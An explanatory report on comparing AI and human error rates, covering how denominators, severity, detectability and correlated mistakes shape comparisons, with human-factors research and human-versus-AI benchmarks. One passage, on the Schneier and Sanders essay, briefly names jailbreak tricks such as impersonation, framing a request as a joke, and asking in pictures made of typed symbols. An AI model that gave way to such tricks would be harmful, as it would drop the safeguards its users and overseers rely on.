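# Whether AI error rates and human error rates can be compared like for like

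## What does an error rate leave out?

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one. A clerk who gets 20 insurance claims wrong out of 1,000 has an error rate of 2%. When an organisation considers giving a task to an AI system, it often compares the system's error rate with a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions. Some definitions of advanced AI also use human performance as their threshold. If the system makes fewer mistakes than the person, it seems to follow that the system should do the work.

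Two error rates alone aren't enough to compare AI and human errors. Each rate depends on choices about what to count, and it leaves out which cases went wrong, how much harm followed and whether anyone could have noticed in time.

Many of the AI systems in such comparisons are language models, which are programs that learn from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. They write answers, summaries or computer code by making that prediction repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, so its owner can load the same file onto many machines and run many copies at once. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that the computers that train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each able to work independently on unrelated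 tasks. Every copy has the same flaws as the original file.

### What counts as a mistake, and as a chance to make one

A hospital's drug error rate can change a lot when only the definition of an error changes. *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* recorded 1,501 opportunities for error and found at least one error in 415 of them, a rate of 27.6%. But 312 of the errors were doses given at the wrong time, and without those the rate is 7.5%. *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, a systematic review, reports a median error rate of 32%, or 9.7% without timing errors. The rate also depends on how far off schedule a dose must be to count as an error. In another review, *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, the median rate of wrong-time errors is 26.9% in seven studies with a 30-minute limit and 5.4% in 22 studies with a 60-minute limit. Those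 studies covered different hospitals, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

AI systems raise the same problem. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into written notes for doctors to sign. They collected suspected errors, then had an AI model review 1,295 of them twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any suspected error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% under the first instruction and 96.5% under the second.

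Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate, which seems right. Two blinded clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that the strict review had thrown out and judged all 13 genuine. That is some evidence for the lenient standard, but 13 is a small number, and people asked by a researcher to check possible errors may be inclined to agree that they are errors. In a comparison between people and machines, the same reviewers should mark both by the same standard. Even then, the rates depend on the standard chosen. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which 31% of AI-written notes contained invented content, against 20% of doctors' own notes for the same encounters. Because the standard faulted a fifth of doctors' notes, they suspect that the results reflect the standard as much as the product.

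Then there is the bottom of the fraction. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. They found 191 sentences that the consultation did not support, or 1.47%. That sounds tiny. But a note in this set has about 29 sentences, and if each sentence carries an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one wrong sentence is

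1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 29, this comes to roughly 35%. So "under 2% of sentences" and "about a third of notes" could describe the same notes, though the share of notes is lower if the bad sentences bunch together in a few of them. Omissions need another denominator because they leave no sentence in the note to count. Asgari and colleagues divided the 1,712 omissions by the 49,590 sentences spoken in the consultations and got 3.45%. That is almost four omissions per note, close to the figure they quote for notes written by people, which average at least one error and four omissions. The human figure comes from other studies with other reviewers, so the match is only suggestive.

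Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of claims by the model o3 were incorrect, slightly fewer than the 12.9% for GPT-4o. Yet 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Part of the difference may arise because the second measure counts only major errors, but o3 also made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to make an error in each one. The denominator also affects the measured size of an improvement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, on the same set of prompts, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

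An error rate also depends on whether it counts questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model says "I don't know" instead of answering. On a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and the earlier o4-mini 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the error rate per question answered is about twice the rate per question asked, and both are legitimate measures. Similarly, crash rates for cars are usually given per mile, but a mile of empty motorway offers fewer chances to crash than a mile of city junctions.

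### The error profile

Even if two parties agree on all of this and count in the same way, their mistakes can differ in everything besides number. In this report, "error profile" refers to these other features. The profile has four main parts.

An error rate leaves out which cases the mistakes fall on. People often make mistakes where one would expect. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors people made on distorted images and found that the pattern followed how hard an image was to perceive much more closely than what kind of distortion it had. Someone who knows which cases are hard therefore knows where to look for human errors.

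An error rate leaves out severity, which is how much harm a mistake does. Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Overall, omissions were nine times as common as unsupported sentences. Among major errors they were only about three and a half times as common (286 omissions and 84 unsupported sentences), because 44% of the unsupported sentences were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

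Detectability is how likely someone is to notice a mistake before it does damage. Engineers have long treated it as a separate quantity. In failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals adopted from other high-hazard industries, a team lists the ways a process can fail and scores each, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that the team then multiplies the scores into a "risk priority number". *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* specifies that a high detectability score means the failure is hard to spot. A rare failure that scores 2 for probability, 9 for severity and 9 for detectability gets 162, while a common one that scores 8, 3 and 2 gets 48. The scores are a team's judgements, so the exact products are only rough. But an error rate measures only how often failures happen, and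 leaves out their severity and detectability.

Correlation, the fourth part, is whether two parties make mistakes on the same items, which can't be worked out from their error rates. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that committees of three people answered 62.5% of a set of AI safety questions correctly, and an AI model 65.3%. It measures error correlation with phi, which is 0 when one party's mistakes don't help predict the other's and 1 when both go wrong on exactly the same items. Phi was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two AI models from different companies. A perfect referee, who picked the right answer whenever either party had it, would have scored 78% to 79% with a person-and-model pair and 74.9% with the two models. Fully independent mistakes would have allowed about 87%.

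### Twenty mistakes in a thousand claims

An invented example shows why the profile matters in practice. A person and an AI system each process 1,000 insurance claims, and each makes 20 mistakes. The person marks 100 claims as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 with mistakes. The AI system marks none. A supervisor has time to check 100 claims from each and corrects every mistake in them.

| | Person | AI system |
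|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims marked as doubtful | 100 | 0 |
| Claims the supervisor checks | the 100 marked | 100 at random |
| Mistakes corrected | 18 | about 2 |
| Mistakes remaining | 2 | about 18 |

Both piles started with an error rate of 2%, but after the same amount of checking, one has nine times as many mistakes as the other. The supervisor would have to check about 900 claims at random to correct 18 of the AI system's mistakes.

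The whole difference arises because the person's flags are informative. If the person had marked 100 claims at random, the supervisor would have found only about two mistakes among them, as with the AI system. Even with informative flags, the supervisor spends time on claims that need no correction, since 82 of the person's 100 doubtful claims were fine. Supervisors also miss mistakes. If the supervisor corrects only 80% of the mistakes in the claims they check, between five and six remain in the person's work and a little over 18 in the AI system's, so the person's advantage is smaller but still large.

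Some evaluators already ask for such numbers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) covers software that reads financial documents and sends uncertain ones to a human reviewer. It recommends reporting the share of documents sent to review, the reviewers' workload and the rate of critical errors among the documents the software accepted without review. In the claims example, that last figure would be 0.2% for the person's unmarked claims and 2% for the AI system's.

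The AI could equally be the one that gives the warning. If a system marked its doubtful claims and the clerk beside it was sure of everything, the table would be the same with the columns swapped. People often miss their own slips and forgotten steps, particularly when tired, and an AI system can flag these for them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the food-assistance programme in the United States, with AI flagging suspect payments and human reviewers correcting them. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it is able to detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises the number to 25. Flagging every detectable error raises these counts only to 21 and 27, because the AI cannot detect some types of error. Unflagged cases can therefore still contain mistakes,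 so some random checking remains worthwhile.

It is less clear whether a language model can flag its own mistakes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models that checked their own answers and held back the 20% they trusted least. On school science questions, Qwen-7B got 27.1% of the answers it kept wrong, compared with 36.9% when it ranked its answers by the average probability it had given their words. On questions about popular misconceptions the gain was smaller, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another simple probability score did better than self-checking, at 37.5%. These models are weak by current standards, and the results show little more than that self-flagging can work and that its success depends on the questions.

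### The Schneier and Sanders thesis

The best-known argument that AI mistakes have their own pattern is Schneier and Sanders's January 2025 essay, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. It begins with the safeguards people have developed over centuries to catch human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams count their instruments, and bookkeepers enter everything twice. These safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. And someone who is bad at calculus will often admit to not knowing the answer.

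Language models, they argue, lack these regularities. AI mistakes stand out for "their weirdness", not their frequency or severity. They come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics, so a model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. They also don't come with admissions of ignorance, since a model sounds equally confident when right and when wrong. These claims concern the location and detectability of errors in the error profile. If both hold, the AI column of the claims table is the typical case, with no marked claims and no suspicious region where checks could be concentrated.

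Schneier and Sanders concede that AI and human mistakes are alike in many ways. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same in people. Models favour familiar answers, such as well-known place names, much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document but remember its beginning and end. Many tricks that get a model to break its rules resemble those of con artists, such as pretending to be someone else or calling the request a joke. Others would fool no person, such as posing a dangerous question in pictures made of typed symbols. People also sometimes make random and incomprehensible mistakes, but Schneier and Sanders think this is rare and often a sign of a more serious problem.

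Schneier and Sanders propose training models to make more human-like mistakes and building new ways to catch the strange ones. They suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which people would not tolerate. This works if the mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but the essay does not examine whether they do. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, repetition only makes that answer look better supported. The essay also relies mostly on examples and gives no error rates or measure of clustering, though both could be measured.

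Schneier and Sanders said they meant the "current crop" of models, which is now nearly two years old. OpenAI's figure of 52% abstentions, from a model released later in 2025, fits poorly with the claim that AI systems do not admit ignorance, although abstaining on one question does not warn users about a wrong answer to another. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that an AI system presents as fact, had also become less common by February 2026. That finding comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, as described in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP. Commenting on the copy of Schneier and Sanders's essay on Schneier's blog, Ray Dillinger warned that models trained two years later would also make mistakes, but different ones and in different proportions.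 An error profile measured on one model may not fit the next, and a checking system built around it may check for the wrong errors.

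## How often do people make mistakes, and of what kinds?

Patterns of human error change more slowly than those of AI models, and researchers have studied the human ones for far longer. An insurance clerk can get a claim wrong by typing 540 for 450, by forgetting to attach a medical report, or by carefully applying an outdated rule. These errors have different causes, and the clerk is much more likely to notice some than others.

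### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A slip is an error in which someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one example, his route to the fish shop differed from his route home by only one turning. If the plan to turn off was not active in his mind at that point, habit took over and he arrived home without any fish. In Norman's account, a practised action mostly runs by itself once the person has chosen a goal, and needs attention only at a few decision points. Slips therefore tend to happen in skilled actions, and *Understanding human failure*, a workplace safety guide, includes them among the errors that even the most experienced people make.

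James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) distinguishes lapses from mistakes. A lapse is a forgotten step, as when someone takes their money from a cash machine and leaves the card. A mistake, in Reason's sense, is a wrong plan carried out as intended. For example, a cook who believes that baking soda and baking powder are the same may carefully measure the wrong one. Safety guides divide mistakes into rule-based ones, where a person applies a familiar rule in a situation it doesn't fit, and knowledge-based ones, where the person has no rule and reasons badly.

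These differences affect who finds the error. Norman observed that people catch many slips as they make them, because the result doesn't match what they meant to do. The cook gets no such signal, because everything went to plan, so someone else may have to point out the error. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, also separates errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. An observer who sees a nurse skip a step cannot always tell whether the nurse forgot it or skipped it on purpose, so a measured error rate may include both.

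### How engineers estimate the chance of an error

Nuclear plants need error probabilities for tasks that operators may never have performed outside a simulator, and engineers estimate them by human reliability analysis. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes 17 methods that might suit hazardous industries. One of the oldest, THERP, breaks a task into steps, takes an error probability for each step from a handbook, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results into a probability that the whole task fails. If a task has four independent steps, each with a 0.3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is just under 1.2%.

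HEART, a quicker method, treats the task as a whole. The assessor picks one of nine general types of task, each with a base error probability *B*. Then the assessor chooses which of 38 "error producing conditions" are present. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *M*, and the assessor judges what share *A* of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The estimate is

*P* = *B* × [(*M*₁ − 1)*A*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1)*A*₂ + 1] × …

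with a ceiling of 1. The base rate is 0.003, or 3 in 1,000, for restoring a system to its normal state by following a written procedure with some checking. Suppose the operator is fairly new and slightly rushed, has lost 24 hours' sleep, and does the job at three in the morning. The table uses the inexperience multiplier from Bell and Holroyd and the other three from Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. The shares are invented.

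| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Multiplier used | Chance of error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | | 0.30% |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.54% |
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.62% |
| 24 hours' lost sleep | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.94% |
| 3 a.m. | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.67% |

The same person doing the same job is now about fifteen times as likely to get it wrong. But this result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. An assessor who set the share for time pressure at 0.5 would get a 9.3% chance of error. Including both lost sleep and the early hour may also partly count the same tiredness twice. Bell and Holroyd list among the method's weaknesses that two assessors can reach very different figures for one task and that some conditions overlap with the description of the task itself.

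The multipliers are better supported than the shares. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data, which led them to keep 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged. But some multipliers have little evidence behind them. The one for having one person too many on the job comes from two early studies and one later one, on people taking their driving test with another candidate in the car.

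Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 test by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, in which 30 assessors estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers already knew. Ten assessors used HEART, ten used THERP and ten used a third method. Estimates from all three methods correlated with the true rates, and no method did clearly better than the others. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for telling a dangerous task from a safe one, but it means that the true rate behind an estimate of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

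The tasks in Kirwan's test were mostly routine. Errors in diagnosing an accident are harder to predict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions by 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 real control-room crews in a simulator. The crews had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. All 14 managed it in the standard version, but 7 did not in a harder version, where the radiation readings that normally point to the damaged generator had failed. The analysts, who had not seen these results, gave widely varying estimates for the same task, often ranked the tasks in the wrong order, and in several cases were too optimistic about the hardest ones.

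The analysts were also sometimes too pessimistic. In another scenario, they thought a crew that missed one deadline would probably miss the next, but every crew that missed the first recovered in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Fourteen crews are also too few to estimate failure rates on easy tasks precisely. If a task has a true failure rate of 19%, there is still about a 5% chance that all 14 crews will succeed, so a perfect score is compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

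### What people get wrong at work

For common tasks there is no need to estimate, because researchers can count. The table gives rates from three kinds of work.

| Work | Each chance to make an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing data from forms once | one field | 0.29% |
| Typing it twice and resolving differences | one field | 0.14% |
| Extracting data from medical records | one field | 6.57% |
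| Giving drugs in hospital, ignoring wrong times | one dose ordered, or given without an order | 10.5% |
| Reading screening mammograms: missed cancers | one scan of a woman with cancer | 13.1% |
| Reading screening mammograms: false alarms | one scan of a woman without cancer | 11.1% |

The three data rates come from *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. People make errors more than twenty times as often when they have to find a value in a doctor's notes, which requires interpretation, as when they copy it from one box to another. The rates behind these averages vary widely, from 0.04% to 6.5% for data typed once. Optical scanning, an early form of automated data entry, had a pooled error rate of 0.74%, higher than the pooled rate for data typed once.

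The drug figure is the median of 34 studies in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, and drug error rates vary at least as much. In *Medication Errors in Vietnamese Hospitals* (2015), observers found an error in 39.1% of 5,271 doses. In *How to get over with medication errors underestimation* (2024), which covered intravenous drugs on three transplant wards, the figure was 98.8%. As with wrong-time errors, part of the spread probably comes from whether each study counts problems such as poor sterile technique. Experts judged that errors in 3.5% of the Vietnamese doses could have had severe consequences.

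The mammogram figures come from nearly 1.7 million American scans that Constance Lehman and colleagues analysed in 2017. About 6 in every 1,000 scans were of women with cancer. For every 1,000 scans, radiologists missed fewer than one cancer and raised about 110 false alarms. Together, these give an error rate of about 11%, nearly all of it false alarms. A reader who called every scan normal would have an error rate of 0.6% but would miss every cancer.

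Error rates can differ widely even within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) describes a study in which clerks at four sites entered data. The project compared two entries of each form and found errors in 0.015% of fields at one site and 2.12% at another, about 140 times the rate. The errors at the worse site were also concentrated in some participants' records. Each participant had nearly 700 fields, so independent errors at that rate would have put at least one in practically every record, but only 44% of records had any.

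People arguing for automation often use a different kind of figure, the share of accidents attributed to human failure. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this share is 50% to 90%, depending on the industry. It cannot be compared with an AI system's error rate, because it leaves out all the times when people did the job properly or caught a problem before it became an accident.

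### Long watches, night work and lost sleep

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watching for submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a clock with a blank face and a pointer that moved one step each second. About 24 times an hour it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In results published in 1948, watchers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline came early, and a half-hour break restored performance. The double jumps were also rare, and people are more likely to miss rare signals even when rested.

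The effect is easy to reproduce in a laboratory, but it doesn't always appear at work. In Britain, two people read each screening mammogram, usually in batches. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 on a trial with over a million women, in which the second reader went through some batches in a different order from the first. If attention faded over a batch, the different order should have helped the pair find more cancers, because they would no longer both be at their worst on the same scans. It did not increase the number of cancers they found. Professional readers may hold their attention better than Mackworth's watchers did, or they may be able to set their own pace, which his watchers could not.

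According to Bell and Williams, people are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, when they are 2.4 times as likely to make an error. They also found a smaller dip in reliability after lunch. In their figures, each 24 hours of lost sleep raises the chance of error by about 20%, while time pressure can multiply it by up to eleven. This suggests that a badly rushed worker in mid-afternoon is more likely to make an error than a sleepless one at night.

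That conclusion needs some caution because Bell and Williams left out studies that measured only reaction times, so a tired person who gets the right answer slowly does not count as less reliable. In driving, a slow response can be as bad as a wrong one. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* also lists fatigue, along with fear, heat and noise, as a condition that makes errors more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

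### Different people, and the same person on another day

A human baseline usually averages over people who disagree a lot. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. Nobody knows the correct price, so the error rate can't be calculated, but at least one of the two quotes must be wrong.

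The book also separates the sources of the variation, using an older study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges typically differed by nearly four. Some judges were harsher than others across the board, which the authors call level noise. Judges also differed in which cases they treated harshly, which they call pattern noise. These combine as squares:

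system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The total noise in this study had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Removing the difference between harsh and lenient judges would have left about 2.4 years, because that difference and the remaining noise were about equal in size. A person's average record is therefore only a limited guide to how they will handle a particular case.

Part of the pattern noise comes from one person judging the same case differently on different occasions, which *Noise* calls occasion noise. The book describes software developers who estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, and whose estimates differed by 71% on average. Testing the same people again next week could therefore give a different baseline for comparison with AI.

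The most famous example of occasion noise, the "hungry judges" study, is probably much weaker than it looks. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern survived when they allowed for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that the same pattern could arise because granting a request takes longer than refusing it. Judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will refuse more of the cases they hear then. Hunger may still have some effect, but a fall from 65% to nearly zero is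 too large to attribute to hunger.

### Planning for human error

Organisations can prepare for human error because much of it depends on conditions they know about in advance, such as time of day, time pressure and inexperienced staff. They can set rest rules for the hours when people perform worst and use checklists to catch lapses. Good design can prevent some slips altogether. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's safety regulator, the HSA, recommends standardising controls so that people don't move a switch the wrong way out of habit from using another machine.

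The evidence for rest rules and checklists is mixed. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found in 2004 that junior doctors in intensive care made serious errors 36% more often on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on one with shorter shifts. But in a trial Landrigan's group published in 2020, serious errors rose when six children's intensive care units tried shorter shifts, possibly because each doctor on the new schedule was looking after more patients. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a surgical checklist, according to a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, but David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall across 101 hospitals in Ontario. How well a rule works can depend on whether people follow it closely or only tick the boxes.

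The evidence for a second check is clearer, at least in data entry. In Garza and colleagues' pooled results, data typed twice had half the error rate of data typed once. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (2020) recommends double entry as far superior to visual checking, whatever the clerk's skill, although correcting the errors had little effect on the conclusions of the drug trials it examined. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (2008) disputes that the extra work is worthwhile. Its check of 800 randomly chosen questionnaires found one wrong age, while an electronic filter flagged 416 entries, 11 of which were wrong.

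Double entry halves the error rate, but it would do much better if typists' mistakes were independent. If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong independently, both would be wrong on the same field less than once in 100,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is more than 100 times that. The studies covered different projects, which may explain part of the gap, but two people reading the same bad handwriting will sometimes misread it the same way, and the person who settles their disagreements can choose wrongly.

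THERP, a method for predicting human error rates, accounts for how much a second person's work depends on the first's. If the second person has an error probability *N* when working alone and depends heavily on the first, THERP estimates their chance of failing after the first has failed as (1 + *N*)/2. If each has a 1% error rate when working alone, that chance is 50.5%, so both fail about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. A nurse who countersigns a dose after seeing a trusted colleague's signature is closer to the dependent case, so a second check catches more errors when the checker works out the dose without seeing the first answer.

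There is no single human error rate for an AI system to beat. HEART's base rates run from 55%, for a wholly unfamiliar task done at speed, to 0.002%, for responding to a command with an automated system's help. A system that got 1% of fields wrong would make about a sixth as many errors as people extracting data from medical records, more than three times as many as an average typist, and fewer than the clerks at the worse West African site. Whether it makes fewer mistakes than a person depends on which people are compared, what task they are doing, the time of day, and who checks their work.

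## Do people and AI systems make the same mistakes on the same test?

Because human error rates depend so much on the task and the conditions, a fair test gives people and AI systems the same cases, instructions, time and tools. Its designers report who took it and whether they were experts or average people, and they mark everyone against an answer key that doesn't favour either side.

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and argued that the usual methods were neither careful enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model outperforms people. Finding out whether people and models fail on the same cases requires a separate measure.

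### The same cases

Insurers, online shops and courts often use photographs, such as one of a cracked phone screen, to help settle disputes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and AI models could tell real photographs of this kind from AI-generated ones. They had six image generators imitate each of 200 real pictures, which made 1,200 fakes. Each of 136 volunteers without forensic training judged 20 pictures, and four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400.

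| | Right on real pictures | Right on fakes | Right overall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 63.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 32.4% | 42.1% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 41.9% | 66.1% |

All four models beat the people on balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on real pictures and on fakes, though two did so narrowly. The people beat every model in the "right overall" column, but that column, unlike balanced accuracy, depends on the mix of real and fake pictures. Half of each person's pictures were real, compared with only a seventh of the models' pictures. Someone who called every picture real would have scored 50% on the people's mix and 14% on the models' mix. The models leaned heavily towards calling pictures real, so their mix lowered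 their overall scores.

How often a person or model would be right at work depends on how common fakes are, so neither column predicts it. If 1 photograph in 20 were fake, GPT-5.1 would be right about 97% of the time and the volunteers 64%. The model would still miss two thirds of the fakes, which are the cases an insurer most wants to catch.

The models may also have had more detail to work with than the volunteers, who saw each picture at a height of at most 450 pixels and could not zoom in. Four of the six generators produced images 1,024 pixels high, and the models may have received the full-size files.

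### The same instructions, time and tools

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their software had matched people at transcribing telephone calls. They used recordings from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

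Researchers had long cited a human word error rate of 4%, but the source was a "personal communication" with no supporting data. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured a rate themselves. An outside company already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person typing and a second listening again to correct the text. One week the team included the test recordings without comment, to measure the error rate of professionals doing their ordinary work.

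IBM researchers doubted the result and ran their own test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). The transcription company knew about the experiment this time, and it picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three transcribers worked independently and a fourth checked their work. Altogether they listened to the recordings 12 to 18 times.

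| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's software | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers on an ordinary day (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Chosen transcribers, many passes (IBM) | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The software did as well as the first group of people or very slightly better. It made about 60% more errors than the second group on CallHome. The IBM researchers concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" for CallHome.

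Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, considered both measurements in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They pointed out that people could do better than even IBM's figure, because a company could hire more transcribers or let them confer, and asked how much human effort the comparison should allow. The answer seems to depend on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to replace its transcription service should use the error rate of transcribers doing their ordinary work, since that is what it pays for now. A scientist who wants to know whether software hears speech as well as people can should use the error rate from careful transcription.

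IBM's procedure also favoured people by reporting the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself, since the best of three scores will usually be a little better than that person's typical score. Microsoft adjusted both the human and the software transcripts. The team reworked the human transcripts by trial and error so that harmless differences in style would not count as errors, which Stolcke and Droppo call "cheating" in the transcribers' favour. It also deleted every "uh" and "um" from the software's output, because under the scoring rules those words could only add errors.

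Equal conditions can also handicap one side more than the other. Xiong and colleagues gave the transcribers the same short clips as the software, with one speaker at a time and no surrounding conversation. People could have used the rest of the conversation and the software couldn't, so, as Stolcke and Droppo acknowledge, the short clips took a possible advantage away from people. The IBM transcribers heard whole conversations, which may explain much of their lead on CallHome, where friends mention people and places that a stranger has to work out from context.

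### Average people or experts

Whether AI does better or worse than people on a test can depend on which people it is compared with. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies in which generative AI models diagnosed medical cases, and compared the models with three groups of doctors. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average.

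| Compared with | Doctors' lead over the models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doctors | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

A headline could truthfully report that AI diagnoses as well as doctors or that it does much worse, but the evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. The difference of 0.6 points was not significant, but the interval runs from a 14.5-point lead for the models to a 15.7-point lead for the doctors, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal. Only 17 of the 83 studies compared models with doctors, and Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the 83 as being at high risk of bias, mainly because the sets of cases were small and the test cases might have been in a model's training data.

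*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* criticises the review because most of the pooled studies did not report their prompts, the instructions given to the models, in a standard form. Nobody can therefore tell how much better the models would have done with different wording. The studies ended in June 2024 and mostly tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The choice of baseline still matters as much with newer models. Comparing a model with a general doctor would be reasonable for a clinic whose patients see one because no specialist is within reach, but not for a specialist hospital.

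Sometimes "human level" means the performance of one person. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. Google's GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with an error rate of 6.7%. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two trained people who tried the same task had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. A year later, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reached 4.94% and announced in the title of their paper that they had surpassed human-level performance, using the first person's 5.1% as the human level.

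Readers can only notice such things if the testers report them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, reports should give the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why. In law, Williams (2026) found in *From Process to Evidence* that studies of errors by legal AI tools use methods too different to compare their results.

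### Reference answers that favour one side

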